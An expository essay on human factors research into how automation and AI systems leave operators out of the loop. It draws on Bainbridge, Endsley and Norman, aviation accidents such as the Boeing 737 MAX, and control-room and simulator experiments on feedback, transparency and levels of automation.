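# Feedback and explainability as ways of keeping operators in the loop of automated and AI systems

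## How automation takes people out of the loop

The operators of an automated system supervise it and must step in when it goes wrong, whether it is an autopilot, the controller of a chemical plant or an AI program that reads brain scans. They tend to lose track of what it is doing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call such operators "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer follow the system closely enough to notice a failure or to take over well. Since the 1980s these researchers have argued that a steady flow of information about the system (feedback) would help. AI researchers have added that a system could also explain its outputs (explainability), and that people might learn from the explanations where it fails.

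### The control loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, describes the idea as comparing the actual result with the desired one, then acting on the difference. With a car's cruise control, the driver sets a speed, the device measures the actual speed, and when a hill slows the car, the device opens the throttle. It needs no information about the hill because it responds to the drop in speed. The loop therefore consists of a goal, an action, a measured result and a correction, repeated continuously.

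A person can also do the correcting. In an invented example, a tank supplies a boiler that draws 40 litres of water a minute, and the tank's inlet valve can let in between 0 and 100. An operator running the tank by hand watches the level and turns the valve when the level drifts from its mark. The operator learns a good deal about the tank this way, such as how far open the valve usually is and how quickly the level responds. When an automatic controller takes over the valve, it holds the level better than the operator did, and the operator sits in front of a screen that shows the level.

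Then a pipe under the tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by 10 litres a minute every hour. The controller keeps the level steady by letting in more water to match the loss, so after *t* hours the valve is admitting 40 + 10*t* litres a minute. For six hours the screen looks normal. By then the leak is taking more water than the boiler, and the valve is fully open. The controller can't let in any more water, so the level begins to fall, and the operator sees the first sign of a problem.

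Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this pattern, in which automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that the trend does not show until it is beyond control. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* recounts a similar case, in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart went on showing the ship on its intended course while it drifted miles away. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water that should have warned them of shoals. The chart hid the failure by combining several inputs into one clean picture with no sign that one was missing, rather than by counteracting the fault as a controller would.

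The tank operator had lost some of the information that was available in the days of the hand valve. Lee and Seppelt describe a similar loss in paper mills, where automation moved operators from the plant floor into control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. They also point to a change in the activity itself. People controlling a process manually act on what they see and learn something new from the results, whereas people who only monitor it have no actions of their own to learn from.

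The operator still has a loop, but a different one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight of AI as an outer control loop around the task, in which overseers watch the system, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and then watch the effects of the intervention. Watching succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the tank example, the outer loop breaks at the first step because the screen doesn't show the valve's position. Adding the position to the screen would be easier than getting operators to look at it and understand it, which was the problem that concerned Bainbridge.

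### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her short paper dealt mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and they usually include the most demanding task, dealing with abnormal conditions. Bainbridge went through what a person needs to deal with such conditions and argued that automation erodes each of those things.

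Operators lose manual skills they don't use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. During a takeover, this lack of skill also makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's own last correction.

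Knowledge of the process also fades when operators rarely use it. Bainbridge held that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing how well it worked, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has had no time to do this. When the tank's level finally drops, our operator does not know whether the pipe, the valve or the level gauge is at fault, and has to work it out while the water drains away.

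Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be expected to pay attention all the time. She cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Plants also tried making operators write down readings in a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

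The last difficulty Bainbridge describes has perhaps held up best. The computer is there because it can decide faster than a person and use more variables, so no person can check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear how much the operator's judgement should count when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". More practice or greater alertness does not solve the problem.

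The paper is a reasoned argument supported by earlier studies and cases, and it does not apply equally to every process. Bainbridge accepted that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is cheap and simple. When a failure runs its course within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. The argument applies most strongly to processes between these two extremes, such as an aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off but which may leave people some time to think. These are also the processes where better information could help.

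Forty years later, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley found the same problems in AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She restated her "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. On this view, reliability makes the problem worse because an operator has little reason to keep watching a controller that fails once in ten years.

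### What an operator needs to know

Testing such claims requires a definition of "aware". The standard one is Endsley's (1988), which the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides into three levels. Situation awareness is perceiving the elements of a situation (level 1), comprehending what they mean (level 2) and projecting what they will do in the near future (level 3). Three hours into the leak, an operator at level 1 has noticed that the valve is 70 per cent open. An operator at level 2 realises that water must be going somewhere other than the boiler. An operator at level 3 foresees that in another three hours the valve will be fully open and the water level will fall.

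To get from the first of these to the others, an operator needs a mental model, which is a working idea of how the system behaves, including when it fails. To make sense of the number 70, for example, the operator has to know that the valve should be at 40 per cent and that the controller will keep compensating for a leak until the valve can open no further. The operator brings this model to every case, whereas awareness concerns the present one.

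Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it with people's own ratings, their performance, or bodily signals such as heart rate. Automation does not reliably lower workload when the work is hard. Lee and Seppelt describe "clumsy automation", which makes easy work easier but adds to the load when work is already hard. For example, a flight management system relieves pilots in level flight, then needs programming just as they are preparing to land and talking to controllers. Reading a new display or explanation also takes effort, so workload is a concern in any proposal to give operators more information.

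Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An operator who leaves the controller alone while the leak grows is over-relying on it. A possible example of under-reliance comes from Bainbridge, who knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She told the story to show how much skill matters to people, and those operators may have had good reasons. Lee and Seppelt trace both errors largely to trust that does not match what the automation can do. Trust changes slowly, and it sometimes depends on things as irrelevant as the colours of the interface. Making operators more trusting or more suspicious is no improvement in itself, because they need to accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones.

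Researchers can observe reliance in an operator's behaviour, but they have to ask about awareness. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, hides the displays, and asks questions about the situation at all three levels. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for instance, the experimenters stopped a simulated flight six times and gave 38 written questions in all, and participants had to turn away from the instruments to answer. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* specifies that the questions should concern only what matters for the operator's awareness, and that each needs a clearly right or wrong answer. In a freeze three hours into the leak, the experimenter might ask how far open the valve is (70 per cent),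 whether more water is coming in than the boiler uses (yes), and whether the level will hold for the next four hours (no).

Freezing works much better in simulators than in working plants, and someone must analyse the task in depth before writing the questions. Reviewers disagree about whether the interruptions disturb the performance under study, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a January 2026 survey of earlier reviews.

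Asking people to rate their own awareness after the task is far easier, but these ratings mostly do not correlate with SAGAT scores. They seem to reflect how confident people feel and how hard they were working, and a good outcome can raise them even when awareness was poor. Endsley adds that people do not know what information they are missing, and that poor awareness often has no bad consequences for them to learn from. The tank operator at hour three, with the level exactly on target, would probably report excellent awareness. All the evidence the 2026 survey found on the validity of self-ratings came from a single analysis by Endsley, whose own method was the standard of comparison. However, the reasons for doubting self-ratings do not depend on that analysis. Misplaced confidence also matters in its own right, because people who think they are well informed have no reason to look again.

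### Feedback, transparency and explanation

Designers can give the operator feedback, transparency and explanations. Feedback is information the system gives, while it works, about its state, inputs, actions and errors. For the tank, this would include the valve's position, the flow through it and an alarm when the two do not match the boiler's demand. Transparency means making the automation's workings visible. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, describe its purpose as letting people evaluate the reasoning behind a system's decisions and actions. A transparent tank controller would show that it responds only to the level and cannot detect leaks. An explanation gives the reason for one particular output or action, for example that the valve opened further at 2.15 because the level had dropped two millimetres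 below target.

Writers use these terms in overlapping ways. The National Academies use "display transparency" for real-time understanding of what an AI system is doing, which includes much of what others call feedback, and "explainability" for backward-looking information about the reasons. Their distinction by time is still useful. The committee thought that in fast-moving work, people decide from the live display, and explanations mainly improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion. When there is time to read and reflect, an explanation may also affect the current decision.

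One proposed way to keep operators in the loop is to give them feedback. The idea is that a person who continually sees what the system is doing will stay involved and notice any drift. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the real problem was poor feedback rather than automation itself. The National Academies state that real-time transparency significantly compensates for the performance lost when operators are out of the loop.

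Bainbridge had already given reasons to doubt that better feedback would keep operators in the loop. She argued that operators will not watch even a good screen if the automatic control hardly ever fails. She also wondered whether people would learn less about a process from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. Endsley, citing her 1995 work with Esin Kiris, attributes the loss of awareness to a combination of poor displays, complacency and lapses of vigilance, and a loss of mental engagement. A better display directly fixes only the first of these. To keep operators in the loop, feedback would also have to fix the others, or at least make up for them.

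The other claim is that explanations give users an accurate mental model of how a system fails. This has become more important with AI because systems that learn from data don't contain a list of rules like the one an engineer could write down for the tank controller. Endsley points out that even their developers often do not know which features of a situation they are using. Users build their own picture of such a system from experience. That picture is often wrong, and it becomes outdated without their noticing if the system keeps learning. Explanations are supposed to correct it, but Gaube and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee understanding. In the tank example, the explanation of why the valve opened at 2.15 is true, but an operator could read a hundred true explanations like it and never learn that the controller cannot detect a leak.

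## Continuous feedback about what the automation is doing

The best-known case for feedback is Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a report written for a Royal Society meeting and published in the society's journal the following year. Many people then blamed "overautomation" for accidents in high-risk industries. Norman accepted most of their observations, including that operators lost track of the system and lost manual skill, but he thought the problem was that the automation of the day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over people's work but could not cope with every abnormal condition, and it gave operators nothing like the running commentary that people working together give one another. He thought designers could improve it by making it either more or less intelligent.

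### Three cases from aviation

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which would normally have swung the plane to the right. The autopilot compensated, as the valve controller did for the leaking tank, until it could correct no further. The plane then rolled and fell 31,500 feet in a vertical dive. The crew had no time to work out the cause, but they recovered the plane, which was badly damaged.

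Another of Norman's cases comes from a captain's voluntary report to NASA. The plane had levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer switch off the autopilot. The plane began to roll. Fuel was streaming out of one wing, the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding the wings level.

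Norman uses the remaining case because it involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod and the captain died. The first officer had told the captain that they were too low and got no answer. He had no reason to find this strange, because the captain, who ran the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered and often flew low. But the captain was incapacitated, and may already have been dead from a heart attack. Norman concludes that a silent human partner can leave a person out of the loop as easily as a machine can.

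I think "silent" is only half of what went wrong on Cape Cod.

The first officer could see that the approach was wrong and had said so. The accident investigators thought the steep descent and high airspeed should have worried him whatever the captain did. They also cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take the controls. Better feedback would have helped the crews recognise the problem sooner, but it would have done less to reduce the first officers' reluctance.

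Norman also imagines a captain handing the controls either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation, since something else is doing the flying. If an engine weakens or a tank leaks, the autopilot compensates and the crew finds out by luck. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and Norman thought the crew would almost certainly have caught either problem much earlier as a result. He cites the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, whose studies of highly social crews found that constant talk keeps everybody informed, trains newcomers and catches errors.

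The comparison is persuasive, but the first officer in it does more than pass on information. He has his hands on the controls, notices a trend and judges it worth mentioning. The captain benefits because somebody else is still in the loop. Norman's estimate of how early the crew would have caught the problem was also a guess, which he planned to test in a formal experiment.

### Alarms and trends

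Norman argues that designers leave out feedback because the automation itself doesn't need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished the job once the device does that. Information for the crew looks like an extra, and nobody misses it in normal flight.

Designers did provide alarms, but Norman considered these a good example of how not to inform people. Each instrument had its own threshold and set off a buzzer or a message when a reading crossed it. The alarms multiplied, and many were unreliable. Simple arithmetic shows that even an alarm that works perfectly has another weakness.

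Suppose a fault forces an autopilot to add half a degree of correction every minute, and the autopilot can apply at most 20 degrees. It reaches its limit after 40 minutes. Without feedback, the flight seems normal to the crew until then, when the plane starts to roll. An alarm set at 90 per cent of the limit, or 18 degrees, sounds after 36 minutes and gives the crew 4 minutes' warning. If the fault grows four times as fast, the same alarm gives them only one minute, so the crew gets the least warning of the faults that develop fastest.

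Lowering the threshold to 3 degrees would give the crew 34 minutes in the original example. But a gust or a slightly uneven load might also require 3 degrees, and a crew that hears the alarm on every flight will learn to ignore it.

A trend display avoids this choice by plotting the correction over time. Suppose that on an ordinary flight the line stays within about a degree of zero. Ten minutes into the fault, it has climbed to 5 degrees without turning back, unlike the pattern a gust would produce. The crew can also see that, at half a degree a minute, the remaining 15 degrees will last another 30 minutes. The display therefore supports the projection part of situation awareness, whereas the alarm only signals that a value is high.

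Norman also wanted the automation to report when it was compensating more than usual. That requires a second layer of monitoring that compares how much the system is compensating with the normal amount. He granted that any competent programmer could write this for a rudder or a fuel tank. The difficulty was detecting faults in other systems that nobody had anticipated. He argued that to catch a fuel discrepancy in the general case, a computer would need a working representation of the aircraft and the ability to reason about what each control setting implied, capabilities that were still laboratory research in 1989.

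No one knew how to deliver such remarks well, either. Norman complained that existing attempts either gave too little information or annoyed people like a nagging back-seat driver. In a later talk about self-driving cars, *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), he asked above all for automation that tells the driver when it is nearing the limits of its ability. His examples were simple signals already used in cars, such as a steering wheel that vibrates when the car leaves its lane and parking beeps that quicken as an obstacle gets closer. He also warned that too many signals are worse than too few.

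### Information that nobody notices

According to Norman, all three crews technically had the information available to them. That kind of autopilot physically moves the pilots' controls, so the control wheel on the leaking plane had been turning slowly in front of two pilots, but neither noticed until the fuel gauge made the captain suspicious.

While Norman was writing the report, he took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. As in the original incident, the second officer missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of that incident. Ordinary cockpit work had distracted him, and the team decided afterwards that the wheel was not a very noticeable cue anyway. One informal session is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may not notice a cue even when they know it matters.

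The wheel and the trend display give much the same information, but the display makes a problem easier to notice. A wheel shows only its present position, so to see that something is wrong, a pilot has to remember where it was ten minutes ago and know where it ought to be. A trend line keeps the history in view, so one glance is enough. In the example above, a crew that looks every 15 minutes finds a correction of 7.5 degrees and has 25 minutes left to respond. The display doesn't help a crew that never looks, and Bainbridge worried that operators of reliable systems would not keep watching them.

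What feedback covers matters as well as its form. Feedback on the system's state shows what the automation is doing and how much capacity it has left, which the China Airlines crew needed to know. Feedback on its inputs shows which measurements it is using and whether they are sound. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed to know that the satellite signal had gone. Feedback on errors shows mismatches between what should be happening and what is, such as a falling level in a tank that is supposed to be idle. One kind cannot replace another. A trend line of the autopilot's correction would have alerted the crew of the leaking plane, but it could not have shown them whether to suspect the fuel, an engine or a sensor.

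### Transparency and the Boeing 737 MAX

Designers sometimes leave feedback out on purpose, and some of them call the result transparency. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, distinguish two opposite meanings of the word. In remote handling and computer networking, a transparent technology is one that people can "see through". Someone working a distant robot arm feels as if they were touching the object directly, and forgets the machinery in between. In human factors, and in this section so far, transparent automation is automation that people can "see into", so its designers display what the first meaning would have them hide. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call the human factors version "apparency", a term from the 1970s that never caught on.

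The Boeing 737 MAX has been described as a system designed so that pilots would not notice its software. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and they had to be mounted further forward and higher up because they did not fit under the wings. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Retraining pilots is expensive, so Boeing wanted the plane to handle like its predecessor and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to an analysis co-written by Mumaw at NASA's Ames Research Center, MCAS imitated the older plane's pitching behaviour and the feel of its control column. When pilots were flying by hand and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

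Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Neither the crew manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new plane mentioned it. Boeing had considered a light to show that MCAS had failed, then merged it with the failure light of another system. In company emails, Boeing staff asked for MCAS to be removed from the manual and the training material. Minutes of one meeting record a warning that if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

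MCAS also acted on data from just one of the plane's two relevant sensors, as a Microsoft article for software developers pointed out. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) gives the deaths as 189 and 157, or 346 in all. On both flights a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

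The pilots had some evidence of what MCAS was doing, so Skraaning and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that the pilots had no way to infer it. Large trim wheels between the two pilots turn whenever the tail surface moves, providing evidence within reach, much like the control wheel in Norman's fuel leak. But the trim wheels also turn on ordinary flights, and the same bad reading had set off a false stall warning from the stick shaker, which rattles the control column. A 737 MAX pilot interviewed for *MAX Saga Spotlights Flight-Deck Human Factors* said that the shaker's noise would mask the trim wheel and take up much of the crew's attention while giving them no useful information.

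People still disagree about how much the crews could have done. Paassen (2021) notes that several authors thought the crews could have responded even though MCAS should not have activated, but describes the failure as new and unique, unlike most emergencies pilots train for. Endsley, testifying to Congress on behalf of the human factors profession, objected to the long habit of blaming pilots, saying it does nothing to fix the underlying design. The official Indonesian investigation, as cited by Skraaning and colleagues, pointed to several causes: the hidden software, the maintenance of the sensors, and a cockpit that overloaded the pilots and obscured the problem.

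A light reading "MCAS active" would have given the pilots feedback on the system's state and identified what they were fighting. Feedback on its inputs would probably have helped more. If the crew had seen at once that the two sensors disagreed, they would have had a reason to doubt both the stall warning and MCAS's nose-down commands. Even without feedback to the crew, the software could have compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they differed, much as autopilots typically hand back control when their data make no sense.

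Hiding what automation does is sometimes acceptable. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers don't need to watch it work. Norman wrote in 1989 that if equipment never failed and could handle every situation, neither feedback nor the operator would be necessary. Boeing assumed MCAS was such equipment but still relied on the pilots to step in if it went wrong.

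### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Accidents can suggest that feedback was missing, but only an experiment can compare the same work with and without it. The most realistic tests come from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments there with licensed operating crews.

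The first two experiments covered automation of individual components. Such automation includes interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which hold a temperature or pressure steady; and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. In the third experiment, the automation carried out the operating procedures itself. It took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power, and the operators stepped in when something failed.

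Jamieson had presented the displays for the third experiment at a 2011 meeting in Oslo, which Johnsen recorded in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011). The displays gave operators ample feedback by the standards of Norman's complaint. One screen showed the automation's planned activities as circles, along with details of the current step and any alarms. Another divided the start-up into sectors, one for each part of the procedure. When the automation ran into a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state until the operator resolved the problem and pressed "Continue".

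The table gives the results as summarised in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments.

| | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Added information | Activity shown beside each component, displays for controllers and programs, verbal messages | Separate displays of current steps, alerts, planned actions and past activity |
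| Situation awareness | No change in experiment 1, higher self-ratings in experiment 2 | No change |
| Rated workload | Lower | No change |
| Performance | Faster responses to upsets, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No gain in goals achieved, fewer deviations detected, fewer checks of system information |

Operators rated their own awareness in the second experiment, so the faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence than the gain in awareness. The messages in the first experiment described only what the equipment was doing, while some in the second also gave the reason for a failure, and those were the ones that raised the awareness ratings.

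The first experiment may have been less successful than the table implies. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) describe what appear to be the same two experiments in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*. In the first, they found no clear effect on the joint performance of operators and automation, and concluded that the interface needed specific changes. The second showed a clear effect. Apparently, adding information was not enough, and the designers had to find out which information to show and in what form.

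The failure in the third experiment is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The automation was doing a different job, the operators had never worked with anything like it, and the added information was on separate screens instead of beside the equipment it described. Skraaning and colleagues think the displays overloaded the operators and distracted them from their main task. The poorer detection is consistent with distraction, but the operators did not rate their workload any higher. Greater trust may also help explain the failure. According to Jamieson's slides, the displays increased the operators' trust in the automation, and people who trust a system more may check it less. The operators also liked the displays and praised the overview they gave, so popularity is not a reliable measure of whether feedback works.

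The crews may also have lost little awareness in the first place. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) searched the 2009 data from the third experiment for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They used awareness and performance scores, video, interviews, and a button that an expert pressed whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of the situation. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew seemed to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17, they concluded that the expected loss of performance under high automation was absent. An automated system that stops and waits for help may leave its operators in a better position than one that compensates without telling them until it reaches its limit.

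The wider evidence on transparency is more favourable than the results of the third experiment. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found large gains in accuracy, moderate gains in speed, and better situation awareness. It also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right. Many of the studies concern displays of an automated adviser's reasoning, which differ from displays of what a controller is doing to a valve.

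Researchers have since moved from constant, high transparency towards transparency that adapts to people's needs, according to Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2024). Norman had already called in 1989 for the amount and form of feedback to suit the people involved and the problem they faced.

### Displays built on the physics of the plant

Ecological interface design tries to address Norman's hardest problem, the fault that nobody had foreseen. It builds displays around the plant's physical constraints, such as the balance of mass and energy, as well as its equipment. These constraints hold even during events the designers did not expect, whereas conventional displays supply the information operators need for expected events.

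The leaking tank shows how this could work. Three hours into the leak, the valve is letting in 70 litres a minute, the boiler is drawing 40 and the level is steady. An ordinary display would give only these three numbers, but an ecological display might draw the inflow against the outflow, so that the missing 30 litres a minute appeared as a gap. The designer would not need to have anticipated a leaking pipe, because the display would show any upset in the balance, including one caused by a faulty flow meter. It would not identify the cause, but it would alert the operator to the discrepancy without needing a computer that reasons about the whole plant.

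In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with six licensed crews in a Halden simulator. They compared three sets of displays for the turbine side of a boiling water reactor. One copied the plant's original wall panels, one improved on these with small trend graphs and other graphics, and one was ecological. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with disturbances that plant procedures covered and three with unfamiliar events that no procedure could resolve. An expert in the control room gave the operators points for actions that specialists had defined in advance as good performance. The researchers scored the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed, and adjusted the scores for workload.

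Averaged over all scenarios and phases, the type of display made no reliable difference (*p* = 0.41). The ecological displays had a marked advantage only when crews were monitoring for unforeseen events before the first alarm. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (*F*(2, 9) = 6.08, *p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The sample was small, at six crews, and the expert watched them live and could presumably see which displays they had. Still, the advantage appeared when operators most need feedback, while a fault is developing and before any alarm has sounded. The theory had predicted that the displays would also help crews deal with unforeseen events after the alarm, but Lau and colleagues found no such benefit.

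## Whether information can replace taking part in the task

Better displays change what operators can see, but the operators' job is still to watch and to step in when something goes wrong. According to a rival account, the job itself is the problem. People learn a process by acting on it, which operators don't do while they are only watching, so more or clearer readings would be of limited help.

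Accidents rarely show whether operators lost track of the situation because they lacked information or because they weren't taking part in the task. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, examined the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The experienced crew had accepted a late change of runway and had to reprogram the flight computer during the descent. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but in the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back while still descending, apparently unaware of how close the terrain was until the ground warning sounded. Endsley blamed both a lack of feedback, because the display showed their route from above but no terrain, and the fact that the crew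 were programming the plane instead of flying it.

An experiment could separate the effect of missing feedback from the effect of not taking part. Four operators would each run a copy of the leaking tank, two turning the valve by hand and two watching a controller turn it. In each pair, one would have the plain screen and the other a better screen that shows inflow against outflow. Then the controller fails, the pipe leaks, and all four have to find the fault. If missing feedback is the whole problem, the watcher with the better screen should find the leak about as quickly as the hand operator with the same screen. If people need to take part, the watcher will be slower however good the screen is. Most of the real experiments include only two of these four conditions.

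### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris published the classic experiment for the rival account in 1995. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that draws recommendations from stored rules. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the participants kept, from deciding everything themselves to leaving every decision to the expert system. At the levels in between, the system only advised, acted once the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant objected. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to decide alone.

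After the failure, participants who had left everything to the system took longer over their decisions than those who had been deciding all along. They also had lower situation awareness, and the size of this loss depended greatly on how much control people had kept. The loss was in comprehension, as participants who had handed over the decisions still perceived the basic facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant.

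Endsley and Kiris considered three possible causes: lapses of attention, poorer feedback, and a shift from working with information to merely receiving it. Either of the first two should have made participants miss the facts as well, which they had not, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was most likely responsible.

This is a good argument against missing facts as the explanation, but feedback can also fail when the facts are all there. Three hours into the leak, the tank operator may read every number correctly and still not realise that 30 litres a minute are being lost. A display that shows the gap graphically leaves the operator less to work out. Endsley and Kiris did not test whether such a display would have helped the participants under full automation. In their experiment, both the participants who did the task by hand and those who watched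 the automation used the plain screen.

The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because acting is a way of getting information. An operator who opens the valve a little and sees the level barely respond has run a small test on the tank. A watcher may have the same instruments but never gets that result, so taking control away from people also takes away some feedback.

### Which part of the task matters

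If taking part keeps operators aware, designers need to know which parts of the task to leave to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) splits control into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. It defines ten levels of automation by who performs each function, as Endsley set out in her slides.

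| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
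| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty people completed simulation trials at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. In normal operation, they benefited most when the computer implemented the tasks. After a failure this reversed, and people who had not been implementing the tasks themselves recovered badly. Recovery was slowest when people could queue tasks in advance for the computer to carry out. Someone who queues tasks, as in batch processing, may still have made every decision, but making decisions alone did not keep people ready to take over.

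The findings on awareness are harder to reconcile with the 1995 experiment. When the computer selected the option, people had higher situation awareness and lower workload, although performance was only slightly better. A simple version of the participation account predicts lower awareness, since people had lost a part of the task that requires thought. Perhaps not having to choose left them more attention for the situation. Endsley and Kaber also found that people and computer together did worse at generating options than either did alone, so sharing a function is not always a good compromise.

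With 30 participants and ten levels, comparisons between individual levels are uncertain. Still, awareness and recovery seem to depend on different parts of the task. Someone can answer questions about a situation well but be slow to act on it.

### Degree of automation

Later researchers ordered these arrangements by degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes on later stages of the work (from gathering information to acting) or does more within a stage. Many hoped that a medium degree would bring most of the benefits and keep the operator in the loop.

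Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 56 engineering students and a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until one of nine faults occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. The student then had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand. One group worked unaided. A second group got an automatic diagnosis, a third got the diagnosis with a list of actions to carry out, and a fourth had an aid that carried out the actions once the student confirmed.

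The simulation made the information available, but using it took effort because most readings were hidden. To check a diagnosis, the student had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults.

All three aids improved performance and lowered workload, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. Only the aid that carried out the actions left students with problems when they had to return to manual work, which agrees with Endsley and Kaber's finding about implementation. Over-reliance appeared with all three aids regardless of the degree of automation, although Manzey and colleagues had expected it to grow with that degree. Making the repairs by hand kept the students able to work manually but did not get them to check the diagnosis.

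A second experiment looked at how people accept an aid's wrong diagnosis. Some never called up all the relevant readings. Others saw readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them. A third group called up the right readings but did not take in what they showed, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking but not seeing". This third group is the clearest support for the idea of passive processing, because they already had the information on the screen and a better supply of it would not have helped them.

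Missed checks are probably the more common problem, though. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed the aid when it was wrong. Most of them had not verified the diagnosis properly, but a minority followed it even after making all the necessary checks.

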